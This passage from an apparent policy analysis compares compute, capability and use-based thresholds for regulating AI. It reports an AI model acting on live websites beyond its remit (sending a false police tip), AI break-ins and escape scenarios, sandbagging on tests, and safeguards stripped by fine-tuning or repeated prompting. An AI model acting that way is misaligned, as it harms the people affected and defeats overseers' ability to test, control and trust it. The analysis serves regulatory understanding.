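If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The ratio may not hold, because BERT was a small model that did fairly simple language tasks, and a benchmark score can miss what a copy has lost. System C used at most 0.3% of A's compute, a tenth of DistilBERT's share, so it has probably lost more. That doesn't show whether C kept A's dangerous abilities. If A refused every question about pathogens, C had no answers on that subject to copy, but it may have learned general methods of reasoning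 that a user could apply to biology.

The compute count is therefore least informative about the models a regulator most needs to understand. The identity of the teacher model is better evidence. If the teacher needed a safety case, a model trained to copy it should at least be tested.

### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who fine-tunes an existing model needs even less compute. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on another 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $83 at the chip prices assumed earlier. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, the modifier would take on a provider's duties under the European Commission's one-third rule only by using over 500,000 times as much compute as this fine-tuning run. The exemption makes sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also covers someone who fine-tunes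 a model to remove its safeguards.

Safeguards on open-weight models are weak, according to AISI, because monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users work only while the developer controls access. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

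This leaves an open-weight developer mainly with the inability argument, because a control argument depends on monitoring, which the developer can't do, and a trustworthiness argument depends on behaviour that users can train away. The inability argument has to cover every version that users might make, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Requiring full affirmative safety would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of a model that could cause the harm in question, unless the developer found a new kind of argument.

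Placing the duty on the original developer is still the most workable choice, because the developer is the last party that can decide whether the weights become public. SB 53 partly does this. Its definition of deployment includes making a frontier model available for "modification" and "copying", so a large developer must publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the weights. But this requirement covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

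The case against such a strict rule is that open-weight models have benefits. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to specialised tasks and some kinds of safety research. Users can also rely on a downloaded model to stay available and unchanged, while a provider might change or withdraw a hosted service. A regulator would have to weigh these benefits for each model. They are largest for models that pose little danger, and those models would pass an inability test anyway.

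### Biology models

Some dangerous abilities may first appear outside frontier models. Pilz and colleagues expect most to emerge in large general-purpose models but make an exception for specialised biology models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period and a millionth of California's threshold.

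More recent biology models are much larger. EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its training, close to the figure for system D. Both models' training compute is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

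SB 53 would probably not cover a model that reads and writes protein sequences, whatever its size, because the law applies only to foundation models and such a model arguably isn't one. The law might apply if a general-purpose AI agent used the protein model as a tool, but it excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. It would be difficult to determine how much each model contributed.

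President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological data. ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have exceeded it, so their developers would have had to report safety tests and security measures to the government, which is far less than a safety case requires. AlphaFold's training compute was a thousandth of that threshold. The order's ordinary threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have applied to a general-purpose model that learned its biology from textbooks and research papers.

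Even the lower compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, because a model's risk also depends heavily on its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for designing them. Two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in risk if only one developer took this precaution. Few developers seem to take any precautions. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models in early 2025 and found safeguards on only 3%. That figure overstates the problem, since many of these tools would be hard to misuse and need no safeguards. A more useful survey would count safeguards only on tools that could contribute to serious harm.

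A capability test could do this sorting, but it would need specialists in biology. Until someone runs one, a general rule would either miss AlphaFold-sized models or impose a duty meant for companies like OpenAI on a large number of academic laboratories, many of which have no compliance staff.

### The defenders' head start

Supporters of a narrow scope can respond to most of this evidence by arguing that the law needs to cover only frontier models. If a danger appears first in one of these models, its developer can discover it, warn others and help them protect themselves before weaker models catch up.

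The first serious test has come in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers now had a similar tool in GLM-5.3. The model could also build complete attacks without human help, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The report comes from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI found the safeguards on earlier open-weight models just as easy to get around.

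The defenders used the time well, but five months was not enough to finish. After a flaw is found, someone must write a fix and every user must install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack a web browser from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it protects users, and a company that updates its systems once a year is exposed for much longer.

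Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week, which a hospital can't do.

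In October 2026, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities gave both of them supporting evidence. It led Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to reconsider the dangers of open models. Lambert described cybersecurity teams as strained, but saw this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were hurrying to repair the internet. That is probably the fairest reading so far. The head start reduced the harm but did not stop the danger from spreading, and it depended on Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model, which no law required.

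Biology is a harder case because a six-month head start would be too short to develop and test a vaccine, even if defenders knew which pathogen to expect. The fastest such effort in history, for COVID-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorised vaccine that had completed large trials. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. AISI also warns against applying its figure for the lag in hacking to other abilities, so the delay in biology could be longer or shorter. For a specialised model with no frontier predecessor, there may be no delay.

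The head start also depends on someone noticing the ability when it first appears. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may discover some dangerous abilities only after release. They want governments to require thorough testing by large developers and to set up ways of sharing the results. A narrow rule that did both would be much easier to defend than one that only required a published plan, because it would also give some protection to everyone outside its scope. The White House's voluntary review can provide a warning, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so it has no control over the models the warning concerns.

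### Harm from ordinary systems

Many harms from AI require no dangerous ability, so they don't appear first in frontier models. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and one of its tools was a risk-scoring model that picked out claims for closer checks. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, well before the first model passed 10^25 FLOP. Officials made most of the worst decisions themselves, and a safety case for the software might not have prevented them, but no compute or size threshold would have required one.

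Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, can help show how common such cases are, but they are less useful for deciding between a narrow scope and a broad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary systems make up 99% of those in use and cause 80% of reported incidents. A frontier-only law would then miss four out of five reported incidents, which supports a broad rule. But each frontier system would cause, on average, about 25 times as many incidents as an ordinary one, which supports spending reviewers' time on frontier systems. Both calculations are correct, but neither accounts for how serious the incidents were. News reports are also more likely to cover famous chatbots than software that rejects people without telling them.

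California's incident data will not help states decide whether smaller models need regulation. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Both developers and the public can report incidents, but the law defines all of them by reference to frontier models.

Small models from large companies can also cause ordinary problems. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with others in which Claude acted on real websites during tests and internal work. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026),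 the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

SB 53 would not have required a report, whatever the model's size, because nobody was hurt and a false tip is far from a catastrophic risk. A test of dangerous capabilities would probably not have predicted the incident either, since almost any modern chatbot can fill in a web form. The incident resulted from giving the model access to live websites and failing to notice what it did there.

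## Drawing the line by tested capability and size of harm

A capability rule applies to models based on what they can do, regardless of what they cost to train or who trained them. It could cover an efficiently trained frontier model, a distilled copy that kept a dangerous ability, or a small biology model, while leaving out a very large model that can't do anything dangerous. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it. Lawmakers can also limit a rule to risks or incidents above a certain size of harm, measured in deaths or dollars. SB 53 uses both criteria to some extent, but only for models above its compute threshold.

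### From a dangerous ability to a duty

Whoever writes a capability rule has to name a dangerous ability, choose a test for it, decide what result counts as dangerous and attach duties to that result. SB 53 leaves most of these choices to large developers, so the working examples are company policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

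The framework applies these levels to three main areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. The duties vary by area. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology requires security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI handles persuasion separately, through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, so a model could become extremely persuasive without reaching any threshold.

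OpenAI defines the dangerous result in words rather than by a score. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The commentary points out that the framework gives no details of the tests, so OpenAI's staff have to judge how many systems count as "many" and which are well defended.

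### The first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements, and began to monitor for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

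OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

For those 25 days, OpenAI treated a lack of evidence of safety as a reason for precautions, which is close to affirmative safety. But OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the tests and judged the safeguards, and it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. A company could not do that under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, where the regulator sets the thresholds.

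The precautions were expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it monitored. If that compute cost $500 million a year (an invented figure), monitoring would cost $100 million, ten times the $10 million assumed earlier for writing a safety case. OpenAI took these precautions partly because of the capability threshold and partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part.

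### Testing a model to learn whether the rule covers it

A capability rule brings back the circularity in *Affirmative safety*, since a developer can't know whether it has to test its model until it has tested it. An early version of the vetoed SB 1047 had a harder form of this problem. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a developer had to determine before training, when there was no model to test, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

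The usual answer is to screen systems first, and Google does a version of this internally. Google DeepMind (2025) describes running early-warning evaluations, then building on them with a fuller assessment of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

How well this works depends on the screen's error rates. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and a quick screen catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

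- Dangerous models caught: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Dangerous models missed: 10 − 9 = 1
- Harmless models flagged: 190 × 0.05 = 9.5, or about 10

About half of the flagged models are harmless. This is acceptable because a false alarm only leads to a full evaluation, which should clear the model. Missing a harmful model is a more serious error, since nobody looks at it again.

If a screen costs $10,000 and a full evaluation costs $400,000, screening all 200 models and fully evaluating the 18.5 flagged ones costs $9.4 million. Fully evaluating all 200 would cost $80 million. The regulator could make the screen more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones.

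| Method | Full evaluations | Dangerous models missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every model fully | 200 | 0 | $80 million |
| Ordinary screen | 18.5 | 1 | $9.4 million |
| Sensitive screen | 47.9 | 0.1 | $21.2 million |

The sensitive screen costs $11.8 million more than the ordinary one and catches 0.9 more dangerous models, so it is worth using if catching a dangerous model prevents more than about $13 million of harm. Evaluating every model fully costs another $58.8 million and catches only 0.1 more, so it is worth doing only if each catch prevents more than about $590 million of harm. These results assume that a full evaluation is always correct, which makes all three methods look better than they are.

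The number of reviewers also matters. A team that can review 27 cases a year could handle the 18.5 from the ordinary screen but not the 48 from the sensitive screen. The regulator would have to hire more reviewers or accept more missed models.

Screening works less well when dangerous models are rarer. If the same 10 dangerous models were among 2,000, the ordinary screen would still catch nine, but it would also flag about 100 harmless ones. Only 8% of the flagged models would then be dangerous, and a team that can handle 27 cases a year would need about four years to evaluate the models flagged in one year. A regulator that extended the screen to every small model on Hugging Face could easily have this problem. It would need to choose which models to screen, for example by how many people download them or whether a developer distilled them from a model that already needed a safety case.

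The regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer to screen an open-weight model. AISI and CAISI have tested such models themselves. This spares a start-up the cost of testing, but the tests usually come too late to stop the release.

### What tests miss

The 90% in the example is a guess, and the real figure depends on how hard the testers try. Testers under-elicit an ability when they fail to bring it out but a determined user could. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 100, and the attempts are independent. Testers who try 10 times have a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance. The testers would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

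Besides making more attempts, an attacker may get more out of a model by using better prompts or better tools, or by training it further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of at least 12 companies and finds that only seven deal with capability elicitation. A company that leaves elicitation out of its policy may still do it well, but an outsider has no basis for assuming so.

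A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists this among the risks it is still developing tests for. The developer, too, has a motive to lower the score if a high one triggers expensive duties. It could train its model to fail the questions in a public test while leaving the ability itself intact. A regulator can make this harder by keeping some of the questions secret and by training a copy of the model to perform as well as it can before testing it.

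Benchmarks also become too easy. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from software flaws. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure, but not how much more capable it is or whether the next model is better. OpenAI also used private tests and expert judgment to rate Astra. A benchmark that has become too easy can still be useful as a screen, because a model that fails easy tasks after serious attempts to elicit its best performance is unlikely to manage hard ones.

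A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a developer tests a model that can only write text, and six months later another company connects it to a library of hacking tools. With those tools, the same model may be able to do much more. SB 53 requires new risk summaries for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, and leaves each large developer to explain how it decides what counts as substantial. Connecting a model to another company's tools probably wouldn't count. A capability rule therefore needs a test before release and either a date for retesting or a duty to retest when new tools become available.

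### Presumption and designation in the EU

The EU uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a proxy for a capability test. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has these capabilities, so the developer must meet the stricter duties without anyone having to test the model first. This removes the circularity for large models.

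To rebut the presumption, the provider has to give well-supported arguments based on the model's particular characteristics. It might show that the model performs like a much smaller one because it was trained with an inefficient method. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

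Below the line, the Commission has to make the case. To designate a model, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or an estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
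- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it
- the number of registered end-users

The list includes both capability and reach, so the Commission could in theory designate a model with modest capabilities that a very large number of people use. But it gives no weights for the criteria, so a developer just below the compute threshold can't tell from it whether to expect a designation.

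When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, its provider's duties therefore depend on which side of the line the model falls. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP must meet the stricter duties, while the provider of one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to. Affirmative safety would put the burden of proof on both providers.

Comparing models with the most advanced ones also becomes a problem over time, because a dangerous model may fall behind newer ones without becoming any safer. A threshold for a specific ability, such as OpenAI's for hacking, avoids this problem. The Commission can also designate only general-purpose models, so most protein-design models are too specialised to be designated, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

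The Commission does not appear to have announced any successful rebuttal or designated any model below the threshold. This is weak evidence of how it will handle rebuttals and designations, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should become public.

### How large the harm has to be

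SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk". The text on AGORA defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
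- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition determines what large developers' risk assessments must cover, and it helps define which incidents they must report. The numbers were a political choice. An earlier version of the bill had a threshold of 100 people but applied to any foundation model from a large developer, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has a lower threshold but applies it only to frontier models.

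The law also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. Testers should therefore compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine and a library, as well as checking whether the model can describe a step in making a weapon. The alternative source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's gives the same help.

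The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. With 200 customers, the CV-screening tool in the earlier example would do an expected $100 million of harm a year. Over ten years that harm would total $1 billion without any incident coming near the limit. The tool also falls outside the definition because it isn't a frontier model and unfair rejection is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

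AB 1 would lower the limit from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters news report republished by Lost Coast Outpost. The table shows the effect on four invented cases, assuming AB 1 leaves the rest of the definition unchanged.

| Case | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model attacks a hospital network unsupervised and 60 patients die | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
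| The same attack kills one patient | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A frontier model escapes its test environment and breaks into a company, but hurts nobody and does $5 million of damage | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic, but probably reportable as a loss of control |
| A hiring tool unfairly rejects 10,000 applicants | Not covered | Not covered |

Changing the death threshold would not cover the break-in, because nobody was hurt. AB 1 covers it separately through a wider duty to report loss-of-control incidents, which is probably the more useful change. Lost Coast Outpost reports that companies disclosed dozens of these incidents in recent months, and many serious accidents in other industries followed near misses in which nobody was hurt. A break-in by a criminal who used a model, with no loss of control, might still go unreported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan would also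 give developers one hour to alert an authority if lives are at imminent risk.

Lowering the limit to one victim would have a larger effect on risk assessments. Suppose that incidents become ten times rarer each time the number of victims rises tenfold. Incidents with at least one victim would then be about 50 times as common as incidents with at least 50. A developer might be able to show that the larger incidents were very unlikely but be unable to show the same for the smaller ones. It would have better evidence about the smaller ones, though, because they happen often enough to study.

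Over-inclusion is also a risk, because the office would receive more reports and have to find the important ones among them. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices that California still has to make. The compute threshold limits the number of reports, because even under AB 1 only companies with a model above 10^25 FLOP would have to report.

According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. This is much closer to a capability rule than to a harm rule, because a model might do this long before anyone could measure the damage.

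### The six systems under a capability rule

A law could require a quick screen of every general-purpose or biology model, then a full evaluation of any the screen flags. The developer would have to make a safety case if the evaluation found a dangerous ability in hacking, biology or AI research, or couldn't rule one out.

| System | Quick screen | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| A: leading closed model | Flagged | Yes |
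| B: equally capable, trained with less compute | Flagged | Yes |
| C: distilled open-weight model | Uncertain | Only if it kept a dangerous ability |
| D: protein-design model | Flagged only by a specialised biology test | Depends on what it can design |
| E: CV-screening tool | Not screened | No |
| F: spam filter | Not screened | No |

The rule treats A and B alike, which neither SB 53's compute threshold nor its revenue threshold can do. It can also cover D, but only if the regulator has a test that works on protein sequences, because written questions about viruses can't test a model that doesn't read English.

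C is the expensive case because its 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost only about $420,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier, so a full evaluation at $400,000 would nearly double the start-up's bill. The start-up could reasonably pay $10,000 for the screen, and the state could pay for the evaluation if the screen flagged C. At 18.5 evaluations a year, the programme would cost the state $7.4 million a year even if it paid for every company, including those that could easily afford it.

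E, the CV-ranking system, again falls outside this rule, and a lower threshold wouldn't bring it in, because ranking CVs requires no dangerous capability. Even a very simple program can rank them unfairly, and the harm comes from letting that program decide who gets an interview.

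## Drawing the line by field of use

A use-based rule can single out the CV-screening tool because it is based directly on the decisions that a system influences. The most developed version, in the EU AI Act, covers an AI system if it is used for a listed purpose, regardless of who made it or what it cost to train.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act because of the product it belongs to. If EU law already requires an outside body to check a product for safety, as it does for many medical devices, AI that is the product or one of its safety components is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

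A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight fields:

- biometrics, such as remote face recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the electricity supply
- education, such as marking exams
- employment, such as filtering job applications
- essential services and benefits, such as credit scoring
- law enforcement, such as judging how reliable evidence is
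- migration and border control, such as assessing asylum applications
- courts and elections, such as helping a judge to research the law

Only the listed uses count. Software that books rooms for job interviews belongs to the field of employment, but Annex III doesn't mention it.

Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. A provider therefore largely determines how its system is classified by deciding what to sell it for.

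### Classifying the CV-screening tool

Suppose a vendor trained system E on past hiring decisions and sells it to rank applicants.

1. Is it an AI system? Yes, because it infers from each CV how to score the applicant. A fixed rule that someone wrote by hand, such as rejecting anyone with a year's gap in employment, would probably fall outside the Act, though it could be just as unfair.
2. What is its intended purpose? The vendor advertises it for ranking job applicants.
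3. Does Annex III list that use? Yes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the recruitment entry includes screening CVs.
4. Does an exemption apply? The vendor can try to claim one under Article 6(3).
5. Does the tool profile people? If so, it can't be exempt.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does a preparatory task. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify.

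When a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 1,000 CVs, the vendor of system E has a weak argument that ranking is also preparatory, even though the recruiter makes the final decision. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes the final choice. Even if the ranking were preparatory, system E would still be high-risk under the profiling exception. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, and system E does this.

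A vendor that still claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the tool, register the tool in an EU database and give the reasoning to the authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept these duties but removed the short summary of the vendor's reasons from the register. A rejected applicant can therefore find out which of the four conditions the vendor relied on, but not why the vendor thought its tool met it.

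### How often companies can't tell

Early evidence suggested that classification would be difficult. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 business systems against drafts of the Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true share in its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI applications to be high-risk. The sample was not representative, and both figures predate the final text, so they are poor estimates of the share of systems that are high-risk today.

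The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. They run to 451 numbered paragraphs, with examples for each field, and should resolve many of the doubtful cases. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on them closed on 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

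The provider first decides whether its system is covered, and the authorities can check that decision later. A field-of-use rule avoids the circularity of a capability rule, because the provider knows what it is selling without having to test for danger. But the provider would save money by wrongly deciding that its system is not covered.

### What the provider must show

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process as data from real use comes in. Other articles set requirements for training data, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

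The provider then writes technical documentation that must "demonstrate" that the system meets these requirements. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider, as in affirmative safety. But a safety case must also include an argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe, and documentation can have all the required contents without one.

Finally, the system needs a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Most Annex III providers do this themselves. They review their own quality management system and documentation, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid using one by fully applying official EU standards, once those exist. If a medical device already needs an outside assessor, its AI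 is checked in the same procedure.

| | Affirmative safety | EU rules for most Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The regulator, as a probability | The provider |
| What does the provider write? | An argument that risk is below the threshold | Documentation that the system meets the requirements |
| Who must accept it before release? | The regulator | Nobody outside the company |
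| What can the authorities do later? | Require a new case | Demand the documents, order changes or withdraw the system |

Self-assessment makes such broad coverage feasible when reviewers are scarce. The rule still suits safety cases in one respect, because a safety case needs a stated use and setting, and an Annex III system has both from the start.

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit. Providers choose their own thresholds in advance and must test the system against them. Suppose system E recommends 30% of men for interview and 24% of equally qualified women. If 10,000 women apply each year, 600 fewer are recommended than would be at the men's rate. The system would pass if its provider required the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's, but a 95% threshold would allow a shortfall of only 150. A provider using either threshold could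 claim to satisfy Article 9, though it might still breach discrimination law.

### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

Drafters of the Act disagreed about when a provider may stop reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino noticed that the Commission's 2021 proposal copied its requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out the definition. For a medical device, the phrase means as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The definition matters because reducing a risk can also reduce the benefit. Lowering the power of an electrosurgical knife makes it less likely to burn a patient, but medical device law doesn't require lowering it so far that the knife stops working. Similarly, ranking applicants at random would free a CV-screening tool of bias but make it useless.

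How much the vendor must spend to reduce the harm is a separate question. Suppose better training data would cost $20,000 and restore 450 of the 600 lost interviews, at about $44 each in the first year. Rebuilding the tool for $3 million would restore another 50, at $60,000 each. A strict reading of "as far as possible" requires both. A reasonableness test would probably require only the better data, because it compares the likelihood and severity of the harm with the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness.

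A reasonableness test can be stricter than a requirement to reduce risk as far as possible, because it can keep a system off the market if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a provider could reduce a risk as far as possible and still be left with such a system.

The final Article 9 combines wording from several drafts. It requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, a phrase from the European Parliament. But it applies only to risks that design or adequate information can "reasonably" mitigate, a limit from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Parliament had also wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text dropped "reasonably". A vendor could therefore argue that the $3 million rebuild is unreasonable, while a rejected applicant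 could answer that it is technically feasible.

Reasonableness is the better standard, but it works badly when the vendor alone applies it. The vendor pays for the precautions while the applicants bear the risk, so even an honest vendor may take too few. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say. Official standards could provide some of that guidance, but they could be circular. In medical devices, following the "state of the art" counts as evidence of sufficient risk reduction, and in practice that seems to mean whatever good companies already do.

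### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the Annex III duties were due to start. The regulation attributes the delay in those duties to standards and national authorities that were not ready on time.

| Systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
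| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A vendor that sells the first copy of its CV tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design, while a competitor whose first sale is in January 2028 must meet all of them. This exemption could discourage safety work, because a vendor that redesigns its tool to remove a bias might lose the exemption. The advantage should fade, since few software companies leave a product unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

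The Omnibus also narrows the product route. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that learns when a gas boiler should heat the house would therefore not count, unless a fault in it could cause a gas leak. Most of the Act's requirements also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

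Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". That description of the changes is mostly right for Annex III, since the Omnibus removed no field from the list and did not change Article 9. But the exception for older systems makes a real difference to a vendor that can sell its product in time.

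### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines several scope rules, as Eichen explains in an article for the privacy association IAPP. Its transparency duties apply to generative AI and to "high-impact" AI, while its safety requirements apply to frontier models. The high-impact class resembles Annex III and covers fields such as healthcare, nuclear power, loans and hiring. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their duties before they launch a product in South Korea.

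Korea had trouble defining the class too. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the draft decree of September 2025 still didn't make clear which systems were high-impact, and essentially left the science ministry to decide from factors such as how widely people use them. Counting users helps identify the tools that can do the most harm, but it makes the class harder to predict, since a start-up doesn't know how popular its product will be. A company in doubt can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

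Colorado has moved away from the EU's approach. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and assess the systems' impact every year. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government.

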